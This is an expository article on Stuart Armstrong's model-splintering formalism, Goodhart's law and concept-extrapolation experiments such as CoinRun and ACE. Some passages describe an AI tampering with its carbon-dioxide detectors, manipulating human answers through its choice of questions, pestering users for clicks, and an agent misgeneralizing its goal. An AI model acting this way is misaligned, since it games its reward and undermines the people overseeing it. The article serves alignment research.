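L is the total error, and Armstrong's theorem of 16 July shows that we can divide it between the two models in any proportion. If r is birelational, then for any α from 0 to 1 there is a joint model on the linked pairs whose distribution over the old worlds differs from Q₀ by αL(r), and whose distribution over the new worlds differs from Q₁ by (1 − α)L(r). When α = 0, the old model is exactly right and all the error is in the new one, and when α = 1, the reverse holds.

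The proof first constructs the joint models for α = 0 and α = 1. When every live old world has a link, the model for α = 0 can be built by starting from the largest flow and sending the unused old probability along any available link. Each unit sent removes one unit of error from the old side and adds one to the new side, so the total stays at L. The same procedure in reverse gives the model for α = 1. For any other α, averaging the two models with weights 1 − α and α gives the required errors. If some live new world had no link, no joint model could give it any probability, so α = 1 would be impossible.

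For the three-world example, one choice of joint models gives these probabilities to the four links:

| α | a₁ to c | a₂ to c | a₃ to d | a₃ to e | Error in old model | Error in new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

In the first row, for instance, c receives 2/3 where Q₁ gives it 1/3, while d and e each receive 1/6 too little. The errors add up to 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/3.

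The theorem holds for every α, so the two models alone don't determine which α is right. Physicists learned from experiments that relativity is more accurate than Newtonian mechanics, and anyone who applies the theorem has to supply that knowledge.

α also does not determine the joint model. At α = 0, a₃ could send all its probability to d and none to e, and the error in the new model would still be 2/3. A result in *Symmetric Splendor* (Chan and Xue, 2024) offers a principled way to choose. Chan and Xue study pairs of joint distributions on the links, one with the correct probabilities for the first model and the other with the correct probabilities for the second. They prove that some pair is closest under every measure of divergence that cannot increase when both distributions undergo the same processing. In the example, the rows for α = 0 and α = 1 form such a pair, and the differences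 between them sum to L. Choosing a closest pair fixes the corrected probabilities of both models, though not always the joint distributions. *Universal Closest Refinement on Measurable Bipartite Relations* (Chan, 2026) extends the result to continuous quantities such as temperature, provided that every world has a link and the relation contains all its limit points.

### L as the severity of an ontology crisis

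Armstrong proposes to use L(r) to measure the extent of an ontology crisis, with M₀ as the old ontology and M₁ as the new one. He lists four elements of such a crisis:

1. The new ontology is a completely different way of seeing the world.
2. The two ontologies make similar predictions in standard situations.
3. They make very different predictions in unusual situations.
4. They give unusual situations different probabilities.

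L combines the last three into one number, but it does not measure the change in how the world is described. Armstrong's slides illustrate that change with the vocabulary of physics, which changed from force, mass and acceleration to space-time, curvature and stress-energy tensors.

Combining the three means that different kinds of disagreement can produce the same L. Suppose 99% of the particles in a laboratory are slow and 1% are fast, and r links worlds with the same speed and the same energy. If the two theories agree about the slow particles but disagree about the energy of every fast one, the old theory is wrong about fast particles and L = 0.02. If the theories agree about every energy but the old model gives fast particles probability zero, the old theory is right about particles its users did not expect to see, and L is again 0.02.

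L also depends on how common fast particles are in the laboratory. If half the particles are fast, L for the first kind of disagreement is 1 instead of 0.02, although neither theory has changed. Armstrong accepts this because he wants to know how severe a crisis is in practice. A low L may mean only that the situations where the models differ are unlikely, in which case L is informative only as long as they stay unlikely.

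L can be large even when the only change is ordinary learning. In the toy gas model, learning that the temperature is 4 leaves three of the 16 worlds possible. With the new model rescaled to sum to 1, the largest flow between it and the old one is 3/16, so L = 2 − 6/16 = 1.625, out of a possible 2. L is therefore much larger for reading a thermometer than for the change from Newton to relativity in the first laboratory. This is the same fault that Armstrong found in AIXI, which does not distinguish a change of ontology from ordinary learning. Comparing the two ontologies before either takes in the reading avoids the problem, but it requires someone to have already separated the change of ontology from the ordinary learning.

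### How much depends on the choice of links

A more serious difficulty is that adding links to r can lower L but never raise it, because every flow that was possible before is still possible. If r links every old world to every new one, any two models of equal total weight have L = 0, even the models of the weather and the chess tournament. Minimising L is therefore not a useful way to choose r, since no relation has a smaller L than the one that links everything. L is meaningful only if r has been justified on other grounds.

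The problem also arises in realistic cases. Suppose that, in the laboratory, r links worlds with the same speed, regardless of their energy. L then drops to zero, although the theories still give different energies for every fast particle.

The red furred cube gives an even more awkward result. Suppose the old model assigns probability 0.5 each to rubes and bleggs, while the new one assigns 0.495 to each and 0.01 to red furred cubes.

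| Links from the red furred cube | Largest flow | L |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| To rubes only | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| To bleggs only | 0.995 | 0.01 |
| To both | 1 | 0 |

The old concepts do not determine whether the cube is a rube or a blegg, and the natural way to represent this is to link it to both. Half of its probability can then go to rubes and half to bleggs, which makes the relation an exact morphism. L is therefore zero in the only row where the classification is open, which is the kind of case the theory of splintering is about.

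Allowing only one-to-one relations would not prevent this, because a fair die and a fair raffle with six tickets have L = 0 under every one-to-one pairing of their outcomes. It would also exclude most changes of ontology, which add or merge details.

Research on neural networks has run into a similar problem. In causal abstraction, a network counts as implementing an algorithm if some map between the network's internal states and the algorithm's steps makes interventions on one match interventions on the other. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, such a map exists between any network and any algorithm, even if the map has to re-encode the network's states one to one. It also reports maps that reached 100% accuracy on a language task in models with random, untrained weights. Allowing only linear maps removes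 the problem, but relies on an assumption about how networks store information. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade a map's accuracy against its complexity. Armstrong's r has the same problem, because the definition of L doesn't penalise a relation for having too many links.

*Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a critique from May 2022, raises the question of what a link means between models that contradict each other. For the two theories of mechanics, there is a reasonable answer. An experimenter can link worlds where the same instruments give the same readings. But that answer comes from experiment, and it covers only the features the instruments measure.

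### Total correlation

For the element that L misses, the different way of seeing the world, Armstrong turns to a measure of how closely a model's features are tied together. It is the sum of the entropies of the single features minus the entropy of their joint distribution:

Σ H(feature) − H(Q).

Entropy, H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a uniform choice among 2ᵏ possibilities has k bits of entropy. Armstrong introduces the quantity, usually called total correlation, as a generalisation of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Austin (2018), in *Multi-variate correlation and mixtures of product measures*, calls it a classical way to quantify the correlation among several variables and notes that it reduces to mutual information when there are two. It also equals the KL divergence from the distribution the features would have if they were independent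 to their actual distribution.

In the toy gas model, pressure and volume are independent and uniform on the numbers from 1 to 4, so each has 2 bits of entropy. The 16 lawful worlds are equally likely, so the joint entropy is 4 bits. Temperature is less even: 1, 9 and 16 each arise in one way, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 in two ways, and 4 in three. Therefore

H(T) = 3 × (1/16) × 4 + 5 × (2/16) × 3 + (3/16) × log₂(16/3) ≈ 3.08 bits,

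and the total correlation is 2 + 2 + 3.08 − 4 = 3.08 bits. It equals H(T) because pressure and volume are independent of each other and together determine the temperature.

Armstrong then adds a feature T′ that is just T under another name. The joint entropy does not change, but the sum gains another 3.08 bits, so the total correlation doubles. Removing temperature has the opposite effect:

| Features listed | Sum of entropies | Joint entropy | Total correlation |
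|---|---|---|---|
| P, V | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| P, V, T | 7.08 | 4 | 3.08 |
| P, V, T, T′ | 10.16 | 4 | 6.16 |

All three lists describe the same 16 situations, and anyone who has P and V can work out the rest. *Total Correlation*, a page in the documentation of the information-theory software library dit, shows the same effect with copies of one fair coin toss. The total correlation is 1 bit for two copies, 2 bits for three and 3 bits for four. The number therefore depends on how someone lists the features as well as on how the world works.

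Armstrong suggests calculating the total correlation of the underlying model at α = 1, where the new ontology is correct, over the features of both ontologies together. He thinks this could measure how hard it is to express the old distribution in terms of the new features, but adds in a footnote that there may be more direct ways to measure this.

The suggestion has at least two problems. One is that the quantity may have no definite value, because the underlying model is not unique. In the earlier example where texture and shape are each evenly split and every texture is linked to every shape, the total correlation is 1 bit if all smooth objects are cubes and 0 if texture and shape are independent. The links allow both cases, and L is zero in each.

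The other problem is that total correlation counts dependence within each ontology as well as dependence between the two. If the new ontology is the toy gas model with its three features renamed, the total correlation of all six features is 10.16 bits. If it is instead an identical model of a separate, unrelated gas, the total is 6.16 bits. But listing temperature three times in the old model raises the total for the unrelated gas to 12.31 bits, more than for the renamed model.

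Subtracting each model's own total correlation fixes this and leaves the mutual information between the two models. This is 4 bits for the renamed gas and 0 for the unrelated one, however many times temperature appears. But mutual information doesn't measure how hard the translation is. Suppose the new ontology describes the gas by a single code number from 1 to 16, with a different number assigned at random to each lawful world. The mutual information is still 4 bits, as for the renamed gas, but translating the codes back into pressures and volumes takes a table with 16 rows.

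## Does the formalism explain Goodhart's law and help values carry over?

Armstrong treats Goodhart's law as a case of splintering. Suppose someone wants V but measures U, and the two agree in every world that has positive probability under the old model. A reward defined on U could then just as well be defined on V. If a new model includes worlds where U and V differ, "maximise U" and "maximise V" are both refactorings of the old reward, but they disagree in those worlds.

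How well the formalism explains Goodhart's law depends on why the measure fails. Scott Garrabrant, another AI safety researcher, distinguished four mechanisms: extremal, causal, adversarial and regressional. Basketball illustrates all four, with height as the measure and skill as the goal.

In extremal cases, the measure takes values far outside the usual range. Suppose a scout has learned from ordinary players that height correlates with skill. The environments in the scout's model include nobody like the tallest person on record, who was 2.72 metres tall and needed leg braces to walk. Extending the model to such people is a refinement in Armstrong's sense, and the correlation between height and skill fails for them.

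In causal cases, someone changes the measure without changing the goal. A team that puts its players in high heels gains height but no skill. The scout's Q describes which heights and skills occur together, but not what happens when somebody alters a player's height, so the new model needs another feature, such as footwear. Armstrong has a similar worry about an AI police officer. During training the law is fixed, so the AI has no reason to distinguish what the law says from whether people obey it. Once the AI is powerful enough to influence the law, its actions can separate the two.

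The formalism fits adversarial cases less well. College players have exaggerated their heights to impress scouts, which weakens the correlation between listed height and skill. The new Q arises because players respond to the scouts' choice of measure. A relation compares two models whose probabilities are already given, so it can represent the effect of the exaggeration but not the reason for it, unless the choice of measure is itself a feature.

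Regressional Goodhart can occur without any change of model. Suppose U = V + X, where X is noise, and V and X are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The expected value of V given U is then U/2, so an option with U = 4 is worth 2 on average. Anyone with the correct Q can work this out in advance. The option with the highest U still has the highest expected V, so nothing splinters. Garrabrant considers this the mildest kind of Goodhart failure and the hardest to avoid.

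Even an extremal failure can occur within a single model. In one of Garrabrant's examples, U and V are positively correlated, but only points inside a large circle around zero are possible. In a small sample, the point with the highest U usually has a good V, but in an enormous sample it lies at the edge of the circle, where V is close to zero. Q is the same throughout, and someone who knew all of it could have predicted the result. The example involves splintering only for a modeller who learned the correlation from ordinary points and didn't know about the boundary. Splintering therefore explains Goodhart failures that come from an incomplete model, but optimising a measure can also fail when the model describes the world correctly.

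In early 2020, before he coined the term "splintering", Armstrong proposed a remedy for extremal cases. Suppose an AI learns from records of cancer operations, each scored by how few cancerous cells remain. Laser surgery would score better than a scalpel, and dissolving the patient in acid would score better still. Armstrong's AI maximises the score while preserving the usual distribution of other outcomes, such as surviving, thanking the surgeon and paying taxes in later years. This rules out the acid and allows the laser. In his later terms, the AI keeps L small between the old and new distributions of outcomes, with each outcome linked to itself. But this method also preserves bad correlations. More patients live long enough to develop dementia when their operations succeed, so the AI would avoid reducing their risk of it. Armstrong proposed letting people tell the AI which features it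 may ignore.

### Two exact morphisms, two goals

To carry a reward to a new model, someone has to choose a relation, and several relations can satisfy the formalism's conditions but lead to different goals. The following example uses only Armstrong's definitions, though it is not his. The old model has one feature, colour, with red and blue at probability ½ each, and the reward is 1 for a red object and 0 for a blue one. The new model adds shape. Red cubes and blue eggs have probability (1 − δ)/2 each, while red eggs and blue cubes have δ/2 each, for some small δ.

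Linking worlds by colour is an exact morphism, because red cubes and red eggs together have probability (1 − δ)/2 + δ/2 = ½, and so do the two kinds of blue object. Linking red to cubes and blue to eggs is also exact, because cubes total ½ and eggs total ½. Both relations have L = 0. Each sends every new world to a single old one, so the refactoring equation fixes the new reward completely:

| Old "red" is linked to | L | Red cube | Blue egg | Red egg | Blue cube |
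|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red objects | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cubes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Eggs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue objects | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows reward what the designer wanted the robot to reject. The names "red" and "blue" would exclude them, but names play no role in the formalism. Keeping the original labelled objects does exclude them, since those were red cubes with reward 1 and blue eggs with reward 0. But these objects fit both "count red" and "count cubes", so they can't be used to choose between the two.

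L would favour one relation if red eggs and blue cubes were not equally common. If red eggs have probability a and blue cubes b, and red objects still total ½, linking by colour has L = 0 and linking by shape has L = 2|a − b|. If cubes total ½ and red objects do not, L favours linking by shape. L favours whichever feature's totals happen to match the old probabilities, and that match is not evidence of what the designer wanted.

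L depends on how common each world is, which matters more here because an optimiser can make rare worlds common. If the odd objects are left unlinked and δ = 0.002, then L = 2δ = 0.004, which suggests a negligible change. But if the robot counts red objects, discovers paint, and uses it until all the cubes and 90% of the eggs are red, L for the same relation is 0.9, more than 200 times as large. To give a warning in time, the new model would have to include the effects of the robot's future actions.

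### A test for reward splintering

In his July 2021 post on reward splintering, Armstrong proposed a test that takes those effects into account. An AI talks to people, who then click either "I'm happy with that interaction" or "I'm disappointed with that interaction". In the training data, the reward is 1 for a happy click and 0 otherwise.

The AI then improves its model. If it adds a feature for whether people began the conversation in a good mood, it predicts clicks better and has no reason to doubt that clicks are the goal. If it adds a feature for smiling and rechecks its training data, it finds that smiles match the reward almost perfectly. The goal could now be clicks, smiles or a mixture. Armstrong says that the rewarded feature has splintered but the reward hasn't, because pursuing either one still achieves both. The reward splinters when the AI meets situations where smiles and clicks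 no longer occur together, such as when people leave smiling without filling in the survey, or when bored people click at random.

To measure this, take a set of candidate rewards ρ. Let d(ρ) be the distance between ρ and the original reward on the training data, and c(ρ) the complexity of ρ. The fit of a candidate is

f(ρ) = exp(−d(ρ) − c(ρ)),

so simple candidates that match the data get the most weight. Let m(ρ) be the highest expected value of ρ that any policy can achieve, calculated with the current Q. Armstrong's measure of splintering is

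Σ f(ρ)m(ρ) − m(Σ f(ρ)ρ).

The first term maximises each candidate separately and then adds up the results, while the second maximises the weighted mix with a single policy. No policy can do better on a candidate than the best policy for that candidate, so the gap between the two terms is never negative. It is zero when one policy is best for every candidate, although Armstrong calls it "always positive". When the gap passes some threshold, the AI concludes that its reward has splintered.

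For example, suppose "clicks" and "smiles" both match the data exactly and have complexity 0.69, so that each has a fit of about ½. The AI has three policies:

| Policy | Expected clicks | Expected smiles | Weighted mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help people | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Pester people to click | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Tell jokes until people leave | 0.1 | 1 | 0.55 |

The best achievable value is 1 for clicks and 1 for smiles, so the first term is ½ + ½ = 1. The best policy for the mix is to help people, which gives 0.8, so the gap is 0.2. If helping were the only policy available, the gap would be zero. Because m covers every policy the AI could adopt, the test can detect a conflict that is still rare in the world, which L cannot do.

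The test uses features and a probability distribution, but no morphisms. All the candidates are defined on the AI's current model. The labelled data, which the AI redescribes in its new features, connects them to the old model. This avoids having to choose links between worlds, although the result still depends on which features the AI has and how it measures complexity.

### Caution, questions and their limits

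Armstrong suggests two responses once the AI has detected splintering. One is conservatism, or choosing policies that do reasonably well on all the plausible candidates. He suggests starting with an over-cautious rule, such as a smooth version of the minimum. This rule can choose a different policy from one that maximises the average. If a gentler form of pestering produced clicks of 1 and smiles of 0.7, it would beat helping people on the average (0.85) but not on the minimum (0.7).

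An extreme candidate can also dominate an average. Suppose a reward matches the training data but assigns a million to some event that never occurred there. With a complexity of 10, its fit is about 0.000045, yet if the AI can cause the event, this candidate adds 45 to the weighted mix and outweighs clicks and smiles. In his interview with AXRP, Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the candidates instead. The logarithm of a million is about 14, so the extreme candidate would add less than a thousandth.

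The interviewer, Daniel Filan, raised a harder case, in which someone has always wanted a high bank balance, and one candidate reward keeps this preference until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length, then reverses it. After that point, this candidate and the one that keeps the preference have nothing in common to be cautious about. Armstrong replied that human values rarely flip without a reason, that people asked about such a flip would reject it, and that a candidate which suddenly doubles the preference is as plausible as one which reverses it, so the two tend to cancel out. The cancellation is only partial, because weights of 2 and −1 average to ½, not the original 1. His first two replies rely on evidence about people, which an AI would need in addition to its features and probabilities.

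The other response is to ask people for more labels, choosing questions that distinguish between candidate rewards that fit well but are hard to satisfy together. Armstrong warns that if the AI can predict that one question would lead people to answers supporting one reward, and a different question to answers supporting another, it chooses its own reward when it chooses the question. He proposes training it on examples of manipulative and honest questions. But a sufficiently capable AI might be able to get any answer it wanted using only questions that count as honest according to those examples, and it could influence the examples in the same way. At that stage, he concludes, people have nothing left to teach it, and it has to extend the reward by its own judgement, perhaps with extra caution.

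### From the formalism to experiments

In 2022, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, his colleague at the company Aligned AI, named the repair of splintering "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept from one model of the world to another. Value extrapolation does the same for a goal or value. If an AI's reward depends on detectors that measure carbon dioxide, and the AI learns to tamper with them, value extrapolation would mean tying the reward to the gas itself. By 2023, Armstrong and three co-authors were arguing that AI alignment requires this ability.

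The category of generalised models had little part in this work. Armstrong said on AXRP that he had built it to make sure one framework could express even the strangest change of ontology. But it was so general that he could easily construct toy examples where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails. He did not know whether it was useful except as a "thinking tool", and expected experiments to answer that question.

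One idea from the experiments does connect with the formalism: unlabelled data can show which features no longer occur together, as a new Q does in the formal definition of splintering. Suppose a classifier trains on images of one digit above another, with 0 above 0 labelled "zero" and 1 above 1 labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but hundreds of smaller ones, such as the upper left curve of a zero, would separate the training images equally well. If new images show a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but if they show digits with mismatched left and right halves, it is between left and right.

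Aligned AI turned this into a test, described in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. The labelled images show smiling faces with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling faces with the word "SAD". In some of the unlabelled images, the face and word conflict. The mix rate is the share of unlabelled images with this conflict. An algorithm has to produce one classifier for expressions and another for text. Mostly random behaviour can score 0.75. Aligned AI's method scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0 to 30%.

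A commenter (probably Holtman, since the company's reply addresses them as Koen) objected that the benchmark looked more like sorting images into groups than coping with unfamiliar situations. One could divide the unlabelled images into four clusters, use the labels to identify the two standard ones, and build both classifiers from the result. Knowing that there are two features to find is already a large hint. The company answered that it intended the benchmark as a toy model of a tool that would monitor AI systems in use, alongside engineers who know the subject.

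The next experiment used an agent that acts, in CoinRun, a simple platform game where a character avoids monsters and lava to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that agents trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end tend to run to the end even when the coin is elsewhere. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained such an agent for 200 million time steps and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. They compared it with Aligned AI's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE). ACE recorded the first 50 time steps in each of 50 new levels, without any reward, and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

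| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the coin | 71.70% |

In the last row, a human supplies one bit of information by picking one of two images. The agent in the row above is a working example of conservatism and needed no human answer. Armstrong and colleagues also show the final agent turning back for a coin that the standard agent ignores, so it seems to have learned a different goal. But the final agent also trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, using its own estimate of the reward, while the standard agent did not. Some of the improvement may come from that practice. The result also covers only one game with two plausible goals, and the best agent still missed the coin in 28%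 of levels.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the algorithm for images and text. Several classifiers learn to agree on the labelled examples and to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most. The user supplies a minimum mix rate, which determines how many unlabelled examples training selects for this.

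This gives a practical way to decide which refactorings are natural, where Armstrong's 2020 definition relied on an unspecified notion of simplicity. A rule such as "all red objects except that one" differs from "all red objects" in a single case, so the two disagree too rarely to meet the minimum. The method also favours boundaries that pass through sparse regions of the data, assuming that human concepts have their boundaries there. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between moral concepts and pictures of birds.

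Daniels and colleagues compared two settings of the method with rival methods on six datasets, at mix rates from 10% to 100%. With the minimum set at 10%, it did best when the true rate was 10%, but less well as the rate rose. With the minimum set at 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above, but poorly below that. Someone therefore has to know or estimate how often the concepts give different answers. In these tests, the researchers used the correct answers to match each classifier to a concept. As in the colour-and-shape example, producing the candidates is a separate task from choosing the right one. Armstrong told AXRP that he considered producing a good candidate most of the challenge, and described asking a human as a stopgap for current systems.

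The reward-splintering test and the training methods in these experiments don't use morphisms, underlying models or L. They compare candidate goals on shared examples, and most of them share little with the earlier theory beyond the word "splintering".

Armstrong's recent work continues in this direction under the name "value generalisation". In *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (2026), posted on 31 August, he divides the task into recognising that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters for values, finding the features that bear on it, and reaching a decision that the AI can then criticise and improve. He still defines splintering as a change in an agent's features or its probability distribution. But he has replaced the relation between worlds with an algorithm that takes the agent's current state and history and produces new features and a new goal.

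Finding the right features corresponds roughly to choosing F and r, which the formalism took as given. Armstrong illustrated the importance of this step by asking Anthropic's model Claude about a "fellow" who is small, pale and a bit stupid, and whom someone is holding by the neck. Claude's reply identified the fellow as human. It pointed out the resemblance to the story in which Diogenes mocks Plato's definition of man by producing a plucked chicken, but did not suggest that the fellow might be the chicken. This was one deliberately misleading prompt, as Armstrong acknowledges. Still, the description left out the feature that mattered, and comparing the features it did mention could not have supplied it.

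Armstrong argues that values are harder to extend than factual concepts. Science could discard vitalism when it stopped being useful, but an AI told to prevent suffering cannot discard the concept of suffering. He expects methods for extending values to also improve AI capabilities, and wants to develop them while systems are still weak enough to control. He also warns that the older image tests have lost much of their value, because a model that has already seen enough wolves, dogs, tanks and forests can pass them without extrapolating.
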